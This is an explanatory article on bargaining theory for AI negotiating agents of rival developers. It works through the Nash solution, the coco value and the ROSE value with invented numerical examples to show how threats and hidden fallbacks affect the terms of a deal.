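# Threat-Resistant Bargaining Between AI Agents of Rival Developers When Fallbacks Are Hidden

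## The bargaining situation: two developers, two agents and what happens without a deal

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that studies parties who could all gain from an agreement but want different ones. For example, two companies that could save money by sharing a laboratory still have to settle who pays for it. The terms usually depend on what each would do without the other, so a company that already owns a laboratory can hold out for more than one that has none. In some theories, the terms also depend on how much damage each side could do if talks broke down. In those theories, a company able to wreck its rival's building would get a better deal even if it never did so.

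AI developers compete with each other but have reasons to cooperate on some things, and they make the agents that firms are starting to use to negotiate. If those agents give better terms to parties that can hurt them, every developer has a reason to acquire the power to hurt. Some theorists have therefore looked for *threat-resistant* solutions, whose payoffs do not change when the parties gain ways to destroy each other's utility at no loss to themselves (utility is a number for how much a party values an outcome). The main candidate is the ROSE value (2022). It assumes that everyone can see all the payoffs, but rivals tend to keep theirs private.

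### What an agent does for its developer

Automated negotiation is older than language models. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) traces one line of it to 1998, when Faratin, Sierra and Jennings described programs that worked out their next offer from the deadline and the other side's behaviour. Language-model agents negotiate in ordinary sentences. In December 2025, for the experiment reported in *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude interview 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how they liked to haggle. The answers went into each agent's standing instructions. The agents then posted offers, countered and closed deals on the company's chat platform without going back to the employees for approval. In the run that was carried out for real, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees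 then met and swapped the goods.

Two features of that market carry over to firms. The agent knows things its opponent doesn't, especially the worst price its principal (the person or firm it acts for) would accept, and it can bind its principal to a deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply chains, notes that once a firm authorises a procurement agent, the agent's offers and acceptances directly set the contract terms. The firm can then bargain with suppliers it could never afford to approach one by one, but the agent will repeat any systematic error with all of them.

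### What rivals might bargain over

The pace of development is a current example of what rival developers might bargain over. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay asking AI companies to improve their models more slowly. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it, while their companies went on releasing products. According to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), any of these companies could slow down alone at any time, but competition has driven much of the progress, so the proposals depend on the others slowing down too. All of them might gain from a joint slowdown, but each would prefer the others to slow down more.

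At the end of November, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), Amodei suggested that Congress consider a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next one, and OpenAI founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how capable the systems may become. Eleven weeks after the first essay, there was no new law and no real enforcement. Without a law to set the length of a pause, companies would have to negotiate it.

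Rivals can also trade safety information, such as a vulnerability found by one laboratory's tests that its competitors could use. Citing a Bloomberg report, Kitson (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* that by mid-September OpenAI had already been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that a 2014 policy statement by the US antitrust agencies offers a useful model for sharing technical threat information, but does not necessarily settle whether competitors may coordinate on pace, capabilities or release dates.

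The discussion of resources such as computing power is more abstract. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation between powerful AIs, considers two AIs negotiating over "some contested resource" (computing power is a natural reading) or over the values of a successor agent.

Agents that bargain for people exist in 2026, and rival developers do hold talks, but in the public accounts of those talks executives speak for the companies. An agent with the authority to bind a laboratory to a slower schedule is hypothetical, and so is a payment from one laboratory to another for its restraint. Agents that can make promises and threats the other side can check are the most hypothetical of all. The Center imagines AIs doing this by deploying subagents under auditable instructions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025)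 still called groups of advanced agents relatively rare, and Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that legal and policy frameworks for models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet". There is a case for working out the theory before such agents arrive. Hammond and colleagues warn that the selfish incentives behind a conflict also push actors to adopt AI for an advantage over their competitors, so handing the negotiation to agents need not make it friendlier.

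### Alder and Birch

Alder and Birch are two invented developers. Birch can cooperate with Alder on a joint project, act alone, or sabotage Alder's work. Alder's only possible move is to pay Birch. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Birch's choice | Alder gets | Birch gets | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Act alone | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Sabotage | −100 | 35 | −65 |

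A dollar is worth the same to both companies, and they can pay each other freely. Economists call this assumption *transferable utility*. If Birch cooperates and Alder pays it 30, the payoffs change from 80 for Alder and 20 for Birch to 50 each. The assumption is convenient, but it leaves out anything a developer cares about that money cannot replace.

If Birch follows only its own interest, it acts alone, because 40 is more than either 20 or 35. A party's *fallback* is what it gets if there is no agreement (also called the disagreement payoff or outside option). Alder's fallback is 10 and Birch's is 40, and the pair (10, 40) is the *disagreement point*.

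The *Pareto frontier* is the set of outcomes at which no party can gain without another losing. With payments, the frontier in this example is every way to divide 100. The disagreement point falls 50 short of that total. A deal is possible only if Alder can pay Birch, because Birch would otherwise lose 20 by cooperating. A rule is *efficient* if it always leads to an outcome on the frontier. Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any outcome off the frontier between parties whose interests partly diverge. This covers wars and lawsuits, and would also cover a failure of these two companies to agree.

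Birch needs a payment of at least 20 to match its fallback, and Alder would do better without a deal if it had to pay more than 70. Any payment in that range leaves both companies at least as well off as their fallbacks would. A bargaining solution has to specify which of these payments they should agree on.

The sabotage would leave Alder 110 worse off and Birch 5 worse off than if Birch acted alone, so Birch would not do it for its own sake. If Birch announces it to get a larger payment, Birch is making a *threat*, which means announcing a harmful action that a party would not take for its own sake in order to gain a better deal. "Pay me at least 20 or I shall act alone" is not a threat in this sense, because Birch would act alone anyway without a deal.

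A threat that would leave the threatener worse off if carried out works only if the other side believes it. Belief may come from a *credible commitment*, which Hammond and colleagues describe as binding oneself to a course of action that others expect one to carry through, because backing out would be impossible or leave one worse off. They add that this ability is dual-use, because it can make extortion as believable as a promise. Suppose Birch has bound its agent to sabotage Alder whenever talks fail. The payoffs without a deal are now (−100, 35). Much of the dispute between bargaining solutions is about whether the disagreement point should be this pair or (10, 40), the payoffs if Birch were free to follow its own interest when talks fail.

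A rule that guaranteed each party only its *maximin payoff*, the most it can secure whatever the other does, would give Alder no protection against sabotage. Alder's maximin payoff is −100, because nothing it can do prevents the sabotage. Birch's is 40, the same as its fallback, so the rule would protect Birch completely.

### When only Birch knows its fallback

So far, both companies can read the whole table. In the simplest models of this kind, bargainers agree at once and waste nothing (Wolitzky 2024, *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation*). Real bargaining is often slow and sometimes fails, and a leading explanation is missing information. A bargainer who does not know the least the other side will accept may offer less than that. The other side may also refuse an acceptable offer, hoping that this will bring a better one. Field studies of union contracts seem to support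 this explanation, since strikes were more frequent and lasted longer where there was more uncertainty over private information.

In the hidden version of the example, acting alone is worth either 40 or 70 to Birch, with equal probability, and only Birch knows which. The rest of the table is unchanged. A party's private information is its *type*, so Alder faces either a type-40 Birch or a type-70 Birch. The even odds are the *common prior*, the probability distribution over types from which both parties start. Two real laboratories may well start from different guesses about each other, which makes the problem harder. Agreement is worth having in both cases, since it yields a joint 100, compared with 50 without a deal if Birch is type 40 and 80 if it is type 70. But the smallest payment Birch could accept is 20 if it is type 40 and 50 if it is type 70, so an offer of 20 would lose the deal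 half the time.

In this version, only Birch has private information. Wolitzky notes that much of the literature makes a similar simplification, because when an informed party makes offers, each offer also signals something about what that party knows, and the models then have a great many equilibria.

When a fallback is hidden, the distinction between a bargaining solution and a mechanism becomes important. A *bargaining solution* is a rule that assigns payoffs to the parties in any bargaining situation, including their fallbacks. A simple example is to split the gain over the disagreement point equally. If Birch's fallback is 40, the gain is 50, and Alder ends with 35 and Birch with 65. If Birch's fallback is 70, the gain is only 20, and they end with 20 and 80. However, applying the rule requires someone to report Birch's fallback, and only Birch can do so.

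A *mechanism* is a procedure that turns the parties' reports into an outcome. It is *incentive compatible* if no type gains by misreporting, and *individually rational* if every type gets at least its fallback. Suppose the agents agree to ask Birch for its fallback and then split the gain equally. This mechanism is not incentive compatible, because a type-40 Birch will answer "70" and collect 80 instead of 65. A fixed payment of 20 for cooperation, whatever Birch reports, removes the reason to lie. But it is not individually rational, because it leaves a type-70 Birch with 40, which is 30 less than it could have had alone. A fixed payment of 50 meets both conditions. Birch then ends with 70 and Alder with 30, and half the time, when Birch is type 40, Alder has paid 30 more than it needed to.

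Threat resistance is a property of bargaining solutions, which take the fallbacks as given. Agents with private fallbacks would instead need a mechanism that relies on what each agent reports. A solution that looks fair when the payoffs are known may fail when a party can gain by misreporting its own fallback. More capable agents may not help much. Hammond and colleagues attribute such failures to a trade-off in which a party that demands more also runs a higher risk of refusal. Because the cause is incentives rather than a lack of skill, they do not count on general progress in AI to remove it. Both agents must also accept the same solution in the first place, which the Center on Long-Term Risk thinks even advanced AIs might fail to do.

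### What else a rival may be unable to see

Of Birch's secrets, the value it puts on its own fallback is the easiest to quantify. Alder may also not know how much harm Birch can do. In the table, sabotage leaves Alder at −100, but Birch may lack the means to carry it out and can easily claim to have them. Or Birch may have means that Alder has never thought of, in which case Birch knows more about Alder's possible losses than Alder does. Hammond and colleagues name uncertainty about an opponent's capabilities as one cause of costly and avoidable conflict.

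Whether Birch would use the means it has is a separate question. If sabotage were worth 45 to Birch instead of 35, it would be Birch's best option without a deal, and so part of an honest fallback, however unpleasant for Alder. Birch might also carry out sabotage because it has bound its agent to do so at a loss of 5, in which case the sabotage is a threat. Alder may receive the same message in both cases. Wolitzky treats hidden valuations and hidden commitments as parallel branches of the theory. In the branch on commitment, even a small probability that a party is committed to its demand can change the outcome greatly, because an uncommitted party can pretend to be committed.

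Hidden commitments can also ruin a deal even when neither side threatens harm. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource. Each can verify the other's commitment only after a delay, so both may find that their demands add up to 120 percent.

In the Alder and Birch example, the only hidden fact is whether the fallback is worth 40 or 70. This keeps the arithmetic short, but a rule that works here may not work when an agent conceals a weapon or an intention. A developer about to send an agent into talks of this kind would want to know whether a threat-resistant solution protects the agents from each other's power to do harm when both sides can see the whole table, and whether it still does when the fallback, the means or the intention is hidden.

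## How threats raise a party's share in the Nash solution and the coco value

John Nash published the best-known bargaining solution in 1950. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, describe it alongside its main alternatives. The Nash solution takes as given the disagreement point and all the pairs of payoffs that the parties could reach together. It selects the pair that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains, where a party's gain is its payoff minus its fallback.

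Alder and Birch have fallbacks of 10 and 40, and cooperation gives them a surplus of 50 to share. If Alder gained 10 and Birch 40, the product of their gains would be 400. Gains of 20 and 30 give 600, and gains of 25 each give 625, which is the maximum. This is the equal split again, with 35 for Alder and 65 for Birch, and Alder pays Birch 45 to reach it. Whenever the parties can pay each other freely, equal gains give the largest product, so the Nash solution splits the surplus equally.

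The same result follows from a formula that shows how the fallbacks matter:

Birch's payoff = ½ × joint maximum + ½ × (Birch's fallback − Alder's fallback) = 50 + 15 = 65

Birch gains 50 cents for every dollar that its own fallback rises or Alder's falls. Birch cannot exploit this as long as the disagreement point stays at (10, 40), because announcing sabotage would not change what Birch does when talks fail.

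### Choosing a threat before the talks

In 1953 Nash let the parties set the disagreement point. Each party names what it will do if there is no deal. The payoffs from carrying out both threats become the disagreement point, and his 1950 solution then fixes the terms. A party that understands the procedure picks the threat that brings it the best deal, even if it would regret that threat if the talks failed.

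*Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) quotes the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten on when each version applies. Threats are fixed if the situation determines what happens without an agreement, and variable if each party can choose among several ways to retaliate and commit to one. Commitment to threats is also a key feature of the bargaining procedure in *Bargaining and Cooperation in Strategic Form Games* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2010), which was developed from Nash's model for any number of parties.

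Alder's only move is to pay Birch, and a payment after failed talks would just increase Birch's lead, so Alder's best threat is to pay nothing. Birch has three threats to choose from:

| Birch's threat | Disagreement point (Alder, Birch) | Birch's lead | Deal (Alder, Birch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate anyway | (80, 20) | −60 | (80, 20) |
| Act alone | (10, 40) | 30 | (35, 65) |
| Sabotage | (−100, 35) | 135 | (−17.5, 117.5) |

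Birch threatens sabotage, which would widen its lead by 105 compared with acting alone. The threat raises its payoff from the deal by half that amount. Alder now pays Birch 97.5 to cooperate. No sabotage takes place and the two companies still earn the full 100 between them, so the solution remains efficient, but Alder ends up worse off than if it had never met Birch.

The same thing can happen in other games. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a report on bargaining between agents who cannot communicate, Treutlein (2023) shows that the Nash solution with chosen threats sometimes gives a party less than it would get in a Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each party's strategy is its best reply to the others'. In the only equilibrium of the Alder and Birch game, Birch acts alone and Alder pays nothing and ends up with 10.

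The solution does not limit how much a party can gain from a threat. Suppose that sabotage would leave Alder at −1,000 instead of −100. Birch's lead is then 1,035, and its payoff rises to 567.5, while Alder's falls to −467.5. Alder would be paying 547.5, if it could find the money, for cooperation on a project that brings in only 100. Birch gains half of the extra 900 in possible damage to Alder, although the project and Birch's own prospects in every row of the original table are unchanged.

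### The coco value

Kalai and Kalai reach the same payoffs by a different calculation, which they call the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value. They begin by splitting any two-party game into two simpler ones. If *A* and *B* stand for the two parties' payoffs, then

(*A*, *B*) = (½(*A* + *B*), ½(*A* + *B*)) + (½(*A* − *B*), ½(*B* − *A*))

In the game made from the averages, both parties always get the same amount, so they have every reason to cooperate. The game made from the differences is a contest in which one party wins whatever the other loses. The coco value gives each party half the joint maximum, which is the best result of the first game, plus or minus the value of the second when both play their best.

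Kalai and Kalai illustrate this with two hot-dog vendors in a beach town. Each must place a cart either at the airport, which has 80 customers a day, or at the beach, which has 200. One vendor earns $3 per customer and the other $1. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally. Their daily profits, with the $3 vendor's first, are:

| | $1 vendor at the airport | $1 vendor at the beach |
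|---|---|---|
| $3 vendor at the airport | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| $3 vendor at the beach | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Without an agreement, both vendors go to the beach and earn 400 in total. They could earn at most 680, or 340 each if split equally, by sending the $1 vendor to the airport.

The contest's payoff in each cell is half the $3 vendor's lead. This is 40 if both vendors are at the airport, 100 if both are at the beach, 260 if only the $3 vendor is at the beach, and 20 if only the $1 vendor is. The $3 vendor leads by more at the beach wherever the other cart stands, and the $1 vendor minimizes that lead by going there too, so the value of the contest is 100. The $3 vendor therefore gets 340 + 100 = 440 and the $1 vendor gets 340 − 100 = 240. To reach these payoffs, the $3 vendor goes to the beach, the $1 vendor goes to the airport, and the $3 vendor hands over 160 of the 600 it earns.

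If the vendors could make a binding agreement but could not pay each other, the Nash solution would give them 420 and 140, which they could reach by tossing a coin for the beach. They would gain 120 and 40 over the 300 and 100 they would earn without a deal. The gains are unequal because the $3 vendor gives up $3 for every $1 the other gains along the frontier of possible agreements. Allowing payments removes this complication, and the major solutions for games with variable threats then all agree with the coco value.

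In the beach town, each vendor would go to the beach for its own profit, not to threaten harm, so the contest leads to the same pair of choices as ordinary self-interest. Kalai and Kalai note that this is a coincidence of their example. Half of Birch's lead over Alder is 15 if Birch acts alone and 67.5 if it commits sabotage, so Birch does best in the contest by choosing sabotage. Half the joint maximum is 50. Adding 67.5 gives Birch 117.5, and subtracting 67.5 gives Alder −17.5, as in Nash's version with chosen threats.

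The coco value can help two agents settle quickly because it gives a single division of the gains that computers can calculate efficiently. Parties who can sign contracts and make commitments otherwise face many possible equilibria, and Kalai and Kalai present the coco value as a natural one to choose. It also rewards sacrifices sensibly. In one of their examples, a party can give up $1 so that the other gains $3, and under the coco value the other party pays $2 in return, which leaves each with $1. To use the value, the parties must be able to make binding agreements that include payments, and they must care only about their average winnings, not about risk. Kalai and Kalai also extend it to some games with private information.

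### The axiom behind the threat

Kalai and Kalai prove that, when everyone knows the payoffs, the coco value is the only solution that meets five conditions (*axioms*, in the language of bargaining theory):

- The payoffs add up to the joint maximum.
- A party that does better than the other in every cell of the table does not get the smaller payoff.
- Adding a constant to all of a party's payoffs adds the same constant to its share.
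- A new strategy that merely mixes existing ones at random changes nothing.
- Giving a party an additional action never reduces its share.

Kalai and Kalai call the last of these conditions monotonicity in actions. Combined with the other conditions, it forces Alder to give up some of its share because of the threat, although it does not by itself require a new weapon to increase its owner's share. Following Kalai and Kalai's proof with Birch's numbers shows how.

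Adding 17.5 to all of Alder's payoffs and subtracting 117.5 from all of Birch's makes the joint maximum 0 and leaves both companies at −82.5 under sabotage. The proof has to show that Birch gets at least 0 in this shifted game. Suppose Alder also had an action that gave both companies 0 whatever Birch did. The joint maximum would still be 0, and by monotonicity the extra action cannot reduce Alder's share, so it cannot increase Birch's. Removing all of Birch's actions except sabotage cannot increase Birch's share either, again by monotonicity. The only outcomes left are −82.5 for both and 0 for both. Birch never does worse than Alder in these outcomes, so its share must be at least as large as Alder's. Since the shares must add up to 0, Birch gets at least 0 in this reduced game.

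Neither change to the game could have increased Birch's share, so Birch must have been entitled to at least 0 before the changes. Undoing the shift raises that minimum from 0 to 117.5. By a similar argument, Alder must get at least −17.5. The two figures add up to 100, so no other division is possible.

Diffractor, the pseudonymous researcher who later proposed the ROSE value, identified the flaw in this argument in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* (2022). A party might well pay a lot to an opponent that could not avoid doing harm, but that does not mean it should pay as much to an opponent with other options. If Birch could do nothing but sabotage, it would be like a natural hazard, and Alder would gladly press the button to escape it. But Birch can also act alone, and prefers that to sabotage.

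Diffractor also gives an example in which an extra option ought to hurt its owner. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver's car has no steering wheel, through no fault of the driver, a sensible opponent swerves, but if the car has a wheel, the opponent can demand that the driver swerve some of the time.

Kalai and Kalai acknowledge that extra actions can hurt a party when there is no arbiter and each party acts for itself. They defend the axiom as a rule for an arbiter, who should reward parties for revealing their options, or at least not punish them, because a larger set of options lets the arbiter find a larger total. This is a good reason to reward Birch for revealing a cheaper way to run the joint project, but it does not seem to apply to sabotage, which adds nothing to the total in any deal.

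### Whether rewarding threats is a defect

Diffractor's main complaint is that if everyone expects the coco value to settle their disputes, everyone has a reason to invent worse ways of hurting opponents, even though nobody intends to use them. In a two-party game, someone who acquires an option that costs them nothing, and that the other side would pay $1,000 to avoid, can demand $500 for not using it.

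One reader of Diffractor's work saw no real problem here, arguing that people recoil from such threats because of empathy and morality, and that the theory already has room for both. Empathy is part of a party's utility function, so a party that hates causing harm will have weaker threats. Morality reflects the many kinds of bargains people already live under, and imagining every possible threat feels like tearing up those bargains and starting again. Nobody wants to do that, but the coco value could still be the right account of what ideal bargainers would agree on.

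How much empathy helps depends on its strength. If Birch's managers would be distressed by harming Alder, that distress adds to Birch's loss from sabotage. Sabotage stops being Birch's best threat only when that loss, compared with acting alone, is at least 110, the same as Alder's. For that to happen, the managers would have to mind Alder's loss almost as much as Alder does, which is rare between competing companies.

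A commenter under Diffractor's post used decision theory to defend the coco reasoning. Under *updateless decision theory* and *functional decision theory*, an agent should follow the policy that works out best overall, even if the policy requires an act that looks bad when the time comes. Such an agent can adopt a policy of going straight in Chicken whenever bargaining breaks down, because the policy gets it better results in practice. The locked-in opponent in the proof is then realistic, since an agent can lock itself in.

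If Birch commits to sabotage, it gets 117.5 when Alder gives in and 35 when Alder refuses. Without the threat it could get 65, so the commitment is worth making if Alder gives in more than about 36 percent of the time. The case for committing therefore depends on what Alder does. Diffractor finds the coco disagreement point suspicious for the same reason, since Birch picks sabotage only because it expects Alder to split the surplus afterwards. If talks sometimes failed, Birch would wish it had committed to something else.

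As a first remedy, Diffractor built the disagreement point from strategies that neither party would want to change if talks failed. The parties may coordinate these strategies with a shared random signal, which makes the result a *correlated equilibrium*. They split the surplus over this disagreement point equally. For Alder and Birch, this restores the disagreement point (10, 40) and the payoffs of 35 and 65. But many games have a range of correlated equilibria, and Diffractor had no principled way to choose among them or a satisfactory version for more than two parties.

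The commenter also pointed out that if self-interest fixes the disagreement point, a party can gain by changing its interests before the talks. Suppose Birch's developers altered their agent to value sabotage at 41 instead of 35. The agent would then prefer sabotage if talks failed, so the disagreement point would be (−100, 41) and Birch would collect 120.5. The commenter did not consider this a strong argument for the coco value, because neither approach gives the parties a reason to report their preferences honestly. Still, a rule meant to exclude threats can reward a developer for building an agent that likes doing harm.

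### What it costs to arm

So far, Birch's means of sabotage have been free. Suppose instead that Birch has to spend 20 on them before the talks. The money is gone whether or not there is a deal, so the cost falls on Birch alone. Its payoff under the coco value is 97.5 after the expense, still 32.5 more than it would get unarmed, but the two companies together now have 80 instead of 100. Birch would be willing to spend up to 52.5 on the capability, and Alder would be willing to spend the same amount on a defence that reliably blocked it.

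Economists regard such spending as *rent seeking*, which means using resources to get a larger share of a total that does not grow. In *Benevolent Mediation*, Canidio and Esteban give the example of a trade union that sets up a strike fund before it negotiates, so that everyone expects a longer strike if talks fail. The firm may respond by laying off workers or investing elsewhere. Companies like Alder and Birch would probably spend on lawyers and lobbyists.

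How much parties put into threats depends on the bargaining solution they expect to use. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002) study this in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, using a model in which two agents claim the same piece of land. Each agent also has secure land of its own and human capital that it divides between making guns and working. Work and land together produce butter, the model's consumer good. If the agents fight, the winner takes all the disputed land, and an agent with more guns is more likely to win. Each agent's fallback is its expected result from fighting.

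Extra land is worth less to an agent the more it already has, so both would rather have a certain share of the land than an equal chance of winning all of it. That leaves room for a deal. The agents choose their guns first and then divide the land by a rule that both knew in advance. Guns therefore cost butter even if nobody fires them. Anbarci and colleagues compare three rules:

- *Split-the-surplus* gives both agents the same gain over their fallbacks.
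- *Equal sacrifice* starts from each agent's ideal payoff, the most it could get while leaving the other just willing to accept, and makes both fall short of their ideals by the same amount.
- The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* gives each agent the same fraction of the largest gain it could have hoped for.

When the two agents are identical, each gets half the land under every rule, but they build the most guns under split-the-surplus, fewer under Kalai–Smorodinsky and the fewest under equal sacrifice. Since building guns uses up labour, both agents are best off under equal sacrifice and worst off under split-the-surplus.

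Agents have a weaker incentive to arm under equal sacrifice than under split-the-surplus. Under split-the-surplus, an agent that arms improves its own fallback and keeps that benefit, while the butter it gives up shrinks a surplus that both agents share. Under equal sacrifice, arming reduces the agent's own ideal payoff and so its share. The agent benefits only indirectly, because its guns also reduce the other agent's ideal payoff. Fallbacks still matter under this rule, but less than under split-the-surplus.

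Anbarci and colleagues could not prove a ranking for agents who differ. In their simulations, equal sacrifice lost its advantage only when the agents differed substantially, and then sometimes no rule was best for both. Neither of the other two rules was ever best for both agents. They left the Nash solution out of the main comparison because it is hard to analyse alongside the others, although in simulations it behaved most like Kalai–Smorodinsky. A later paper, *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource in the Context of the Classical Liberal Argument for Peace*, includes it in a model where the parties can also trade. If the gains from trade are large enough, either equal sacrifice or split-the-surplus can support peace without arms, whereas Nash bargaining always leads to some arming.

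These results do not carry over directly to Alder and Birch. The rules differ in the land model because the agents cannot pay each other in something both value equally. With free payments, the rules give the same answer. Birch's ideal payoff is 90 and Alder's is 60, so an equal sacrifice of 25 again leaves Birch with 65 and Alder with 35. Two developers who can settle everything in money would therefore gain nothing by switching between these rules.

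The model also assumes that the agents agree on a rule before they arm. Once they have armed, a change of rule that helps one agent hurts the other, so a well-armed agent has no reason to give up a rule that favours it. Anbarci and colleagues suggest that diplomats who condemn threats while their own countries arm may be helping to maintain a norm that limits the waste from arming. The agents in their model still build guns even under the equal-sacrifice rule.

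## The ROSE value: a solution that ignores the power to destroy

Under the ROSE value, Birch would have no reason to build the means of sabotage. Diffractor proposed the ROSE value as a replacement for the coco value on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. The general definition is technical, but when one company chooses what to do and the other can only pay, the ROSE value depends on two numbers.

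### When only one company can act

The first number is the most Birch can earn by following its own interest, which is the 40 it gets from acting alone. The second is the joint maximum of 100. Alder offers to raise Birch's earnings to 40 if Birch cooperates, plus a token amount to break the tie. Birch earns 20 from the project itself, so Alder pays it another 20. Leaving out the token amount, Birch ends with 40 and Alder with 60.

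Sabotage is worth only 35 to Birch and adds nothing to the joint maximum, so the damage it would do to Alder doesn't affect the ROSE value. The table compares the ROSE value with the coco value and with an equal split of the surplus over the fallbacks that would result if Birch acted in its own interest. Each cell gives Alder's payoff first.

| Rule | Original example | Sabotage leaves Alder at −1,000 | Sabotage is worth 41 to Birch |
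|---|---|---|---|
| Coco value | −17.5, 117.5 | −467.5, 567.5 | −20.5, 120.5 |
| Equal split | 35, 65 | 35, 65 | −20.5, 120.5 |
| ROSE value | 60, 40 | 60, 40 | 59, 41 |

Diffractor had tried a version of the equal split, which looks like the natural way to ignore threats, in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* The problem, shown in the last column, is that a change of 0.02 in Birch's preferences can raise its payoff by 55. If sabotage were worth 39.99 to Birch, Birch would act alone when talks failed, and its share would be 65. If sabotage were worth 40.01, its share would be just over 120.

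A solution is *continuous* if small changes in the payoffs cause only small changes in the result. Diffractor wants continuity because a small conditional payment should be enough to undo a small shift in an opponent's preferences. Alder could restore Birch's earlier incentives by promising it slightly more than 0.01 for acting alone instead of committing sabotage, so it would make little sense for Alder to hand over 55.

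The ROSE value also changes what Birch has reason to invest in. Birch would spend up to 52.5 on the means of sabotage under the coco value, but nothing under the ROSE value. The ROSE value would, however, give it a full dollar for every dollar its best independent option improved, compared with 50 cents under the equal split. If Birch's fallback were 70, it would get 70.

Birch gains nothing from the joint project in any of these cases, since it could have earned the same alone. One reader objected that this would ruin an honest baker. Once the bread is baked, the baker can only hand it over or throw it away, so the customer need pay no more than a cent. The same reader suggested that the two could agree on a price before the bread is baked. If the ingredients cost $1, a customer who is sure to want the bread would pay $1.01, and one who will want it half the time could pay $2.02 on the days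 she does. This covers the baker's costs but leaves almost no profit.

### Why no other solution satisfies the axioms

For cases in which one party can only pay, Diffractor proved that the ROSE value is the only solution that satisfies five axioms. Applied to Alder and Birch, they are:

- *Maximin*: neither company gets less than it can guarantee itself.
- *Threat resistance*: costless buttons for destroying utility do not change the payoffs.
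- *Redundancy*: a new action that merely duplicates what Birch can already do changes nothing.
- *Efficiency*: the payoffs add up to the joint maximum.
- *Monotonicity for the acting side*: an extra action never reduces Birch's payoff.

The proof begins with a simpler game that has only one acceptable solution and turns it into the real game one step at a time.

1. Birch starts with two actions. It can cooperate, which gives Alder 80 and Birch 20, or press a special button that gives Alder 60 and Birch 40. Birch can guarantee itself 40 by pressing the button, and Alder gets at least 60 either way. These guarantees already add up to the joint maximum of 100, so by the maximin axiom the payoffs must be 60 and 40.

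2. Birch now receives a weapon that can destroy any amount of Alder's utility or its own, up to some large limit, and that it can use alongside either action. By threat resistance, the payoffs stay at 60 and 40.

3. Birch regains its missing actions. Acting alone gives Alder 10 and Birch 40, which Birch could already achieve by pressing the special button and destroying 50 of Alder's utility. Sabotage gives −100 and 35, the same as pressing the button and destroying 160 of Alder's utility and 5 of its own. Both actions are redundant, so the payoffs don't change.

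4. Finally, Birch loses the weapon and the special button, which leaves exactly the original game. Losing actions cannot have increased Birch's payoff, so it gets at most 40. It can still earn 40 by acting alone, so by the maximin axiom it gets at least 40. By efficiency, Alder gets the remaining 60.

The third step works because none of Birch's original actions gives Birch more than 40. The starting game must contain every action that gives Alder at least 60, because destruction could not reproduce an action that leaves Alder better off than the button does. Diffractor notes that the solution turns out to be continuous, even though continuity is not an axiom here and the proof never uses it.

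Monotonicity seems to be the condition that forced Alder to pay for threats under the coco value. Kalai and Kalai's proof requires it for both parties because the proof gives Alder an extra action too, while Diffractor's proof requires it only for Birch. Alder's only move is to pay, so it cannot exploit Birch's extra options the way a driver in Chicken exploits an opponent's ability to swerve.

Anyone who would rather give Birch 65 must reject at least one axiom, and the equal split violates this last one. Suppose Birch finds a less disruptive way of acting alone, which changes the fallbacks to 41 for Birch and 50 for Alder. Splitting the remaining 9 equally gives Birch 45.5, which is 19.5 less than before, so Birch would do better to keep its discovery secret. Under the ROSE value, the discovery would raise Birch's payoff from 40 to 41.

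### The formula when both sides can act

If both sides have moves, the calculation starts with what each could extract from the other. Suppose one party has made its move and the other is about to reply. The reply that is best for the two together may differ from the one that the replying party would choose for itself. The first party can pay for the better reply, and the payment only has to bring the other up to what it would have earned selfishly. The *extractable surplus* of a move is what remains for the party that made it:

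Extractable surplus = largest joint total that a reply can produce − most the other party could earn by replying

Let *S*₁ and *S*₂ be the largest extractable surpluses that parties 1 and 2 can achieve with any of their moves, including random mixtures. The ROSE values are:

Party 1's payoff = ½ × joint maximum + ½ × (*S*₁ − *S*₂)

Party 2's payoff = ½ × joint maximum + ½ × (*S*₂ − *S*₁)

These equations have the same structure as the coco value, but they compare how much each party could gain from a deal with a self-interested opponent instead of how far one is ahead of the other. Alder's surplus is 100 − 40 = 60. Birch's best move is to act alone, which yields a joint total of 50. Alder gets 10 of that, so Birch's surplus is 50 − 10 = 40. Half the joint maximum is 50 and half the difference between the surpluses is 10, so Alder again gets 50 + 10 = 60 and Birch gets 50 − 10 = 40.

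Kalai and Kalai's example of two hot-dog vendors is a fuller test because both vendors have a real choice. The table uses the same daily profits as before and shows what each vendor could extract from each location.

| Who moves, and where | Largest joint total after the reply | Other vendor's selfish best | Extractable surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 vendor, airport | 440 | 200 | 240 |
| $3 vendor, beach | 680 | 100 | 580 |
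| $1 vendor, airport | 680 | 600 | 80 |
| $1 vendor, beach | 440 | 300 | 140 |

Neither vendor can do better by choosing a location at random, so the best surpluses are 580 and 140. Half the joint maximum of 680 is 340, and half the difference between the surpluses is 220. The $3 vendor gets 340 + 220 = 560, and the $1 vendor gets 340 − 220 = 120. To reach these payoffs, the $3 vendor takes the beach, earns 600 and pays 40 to the other vendor, who earns 80 at the airport.

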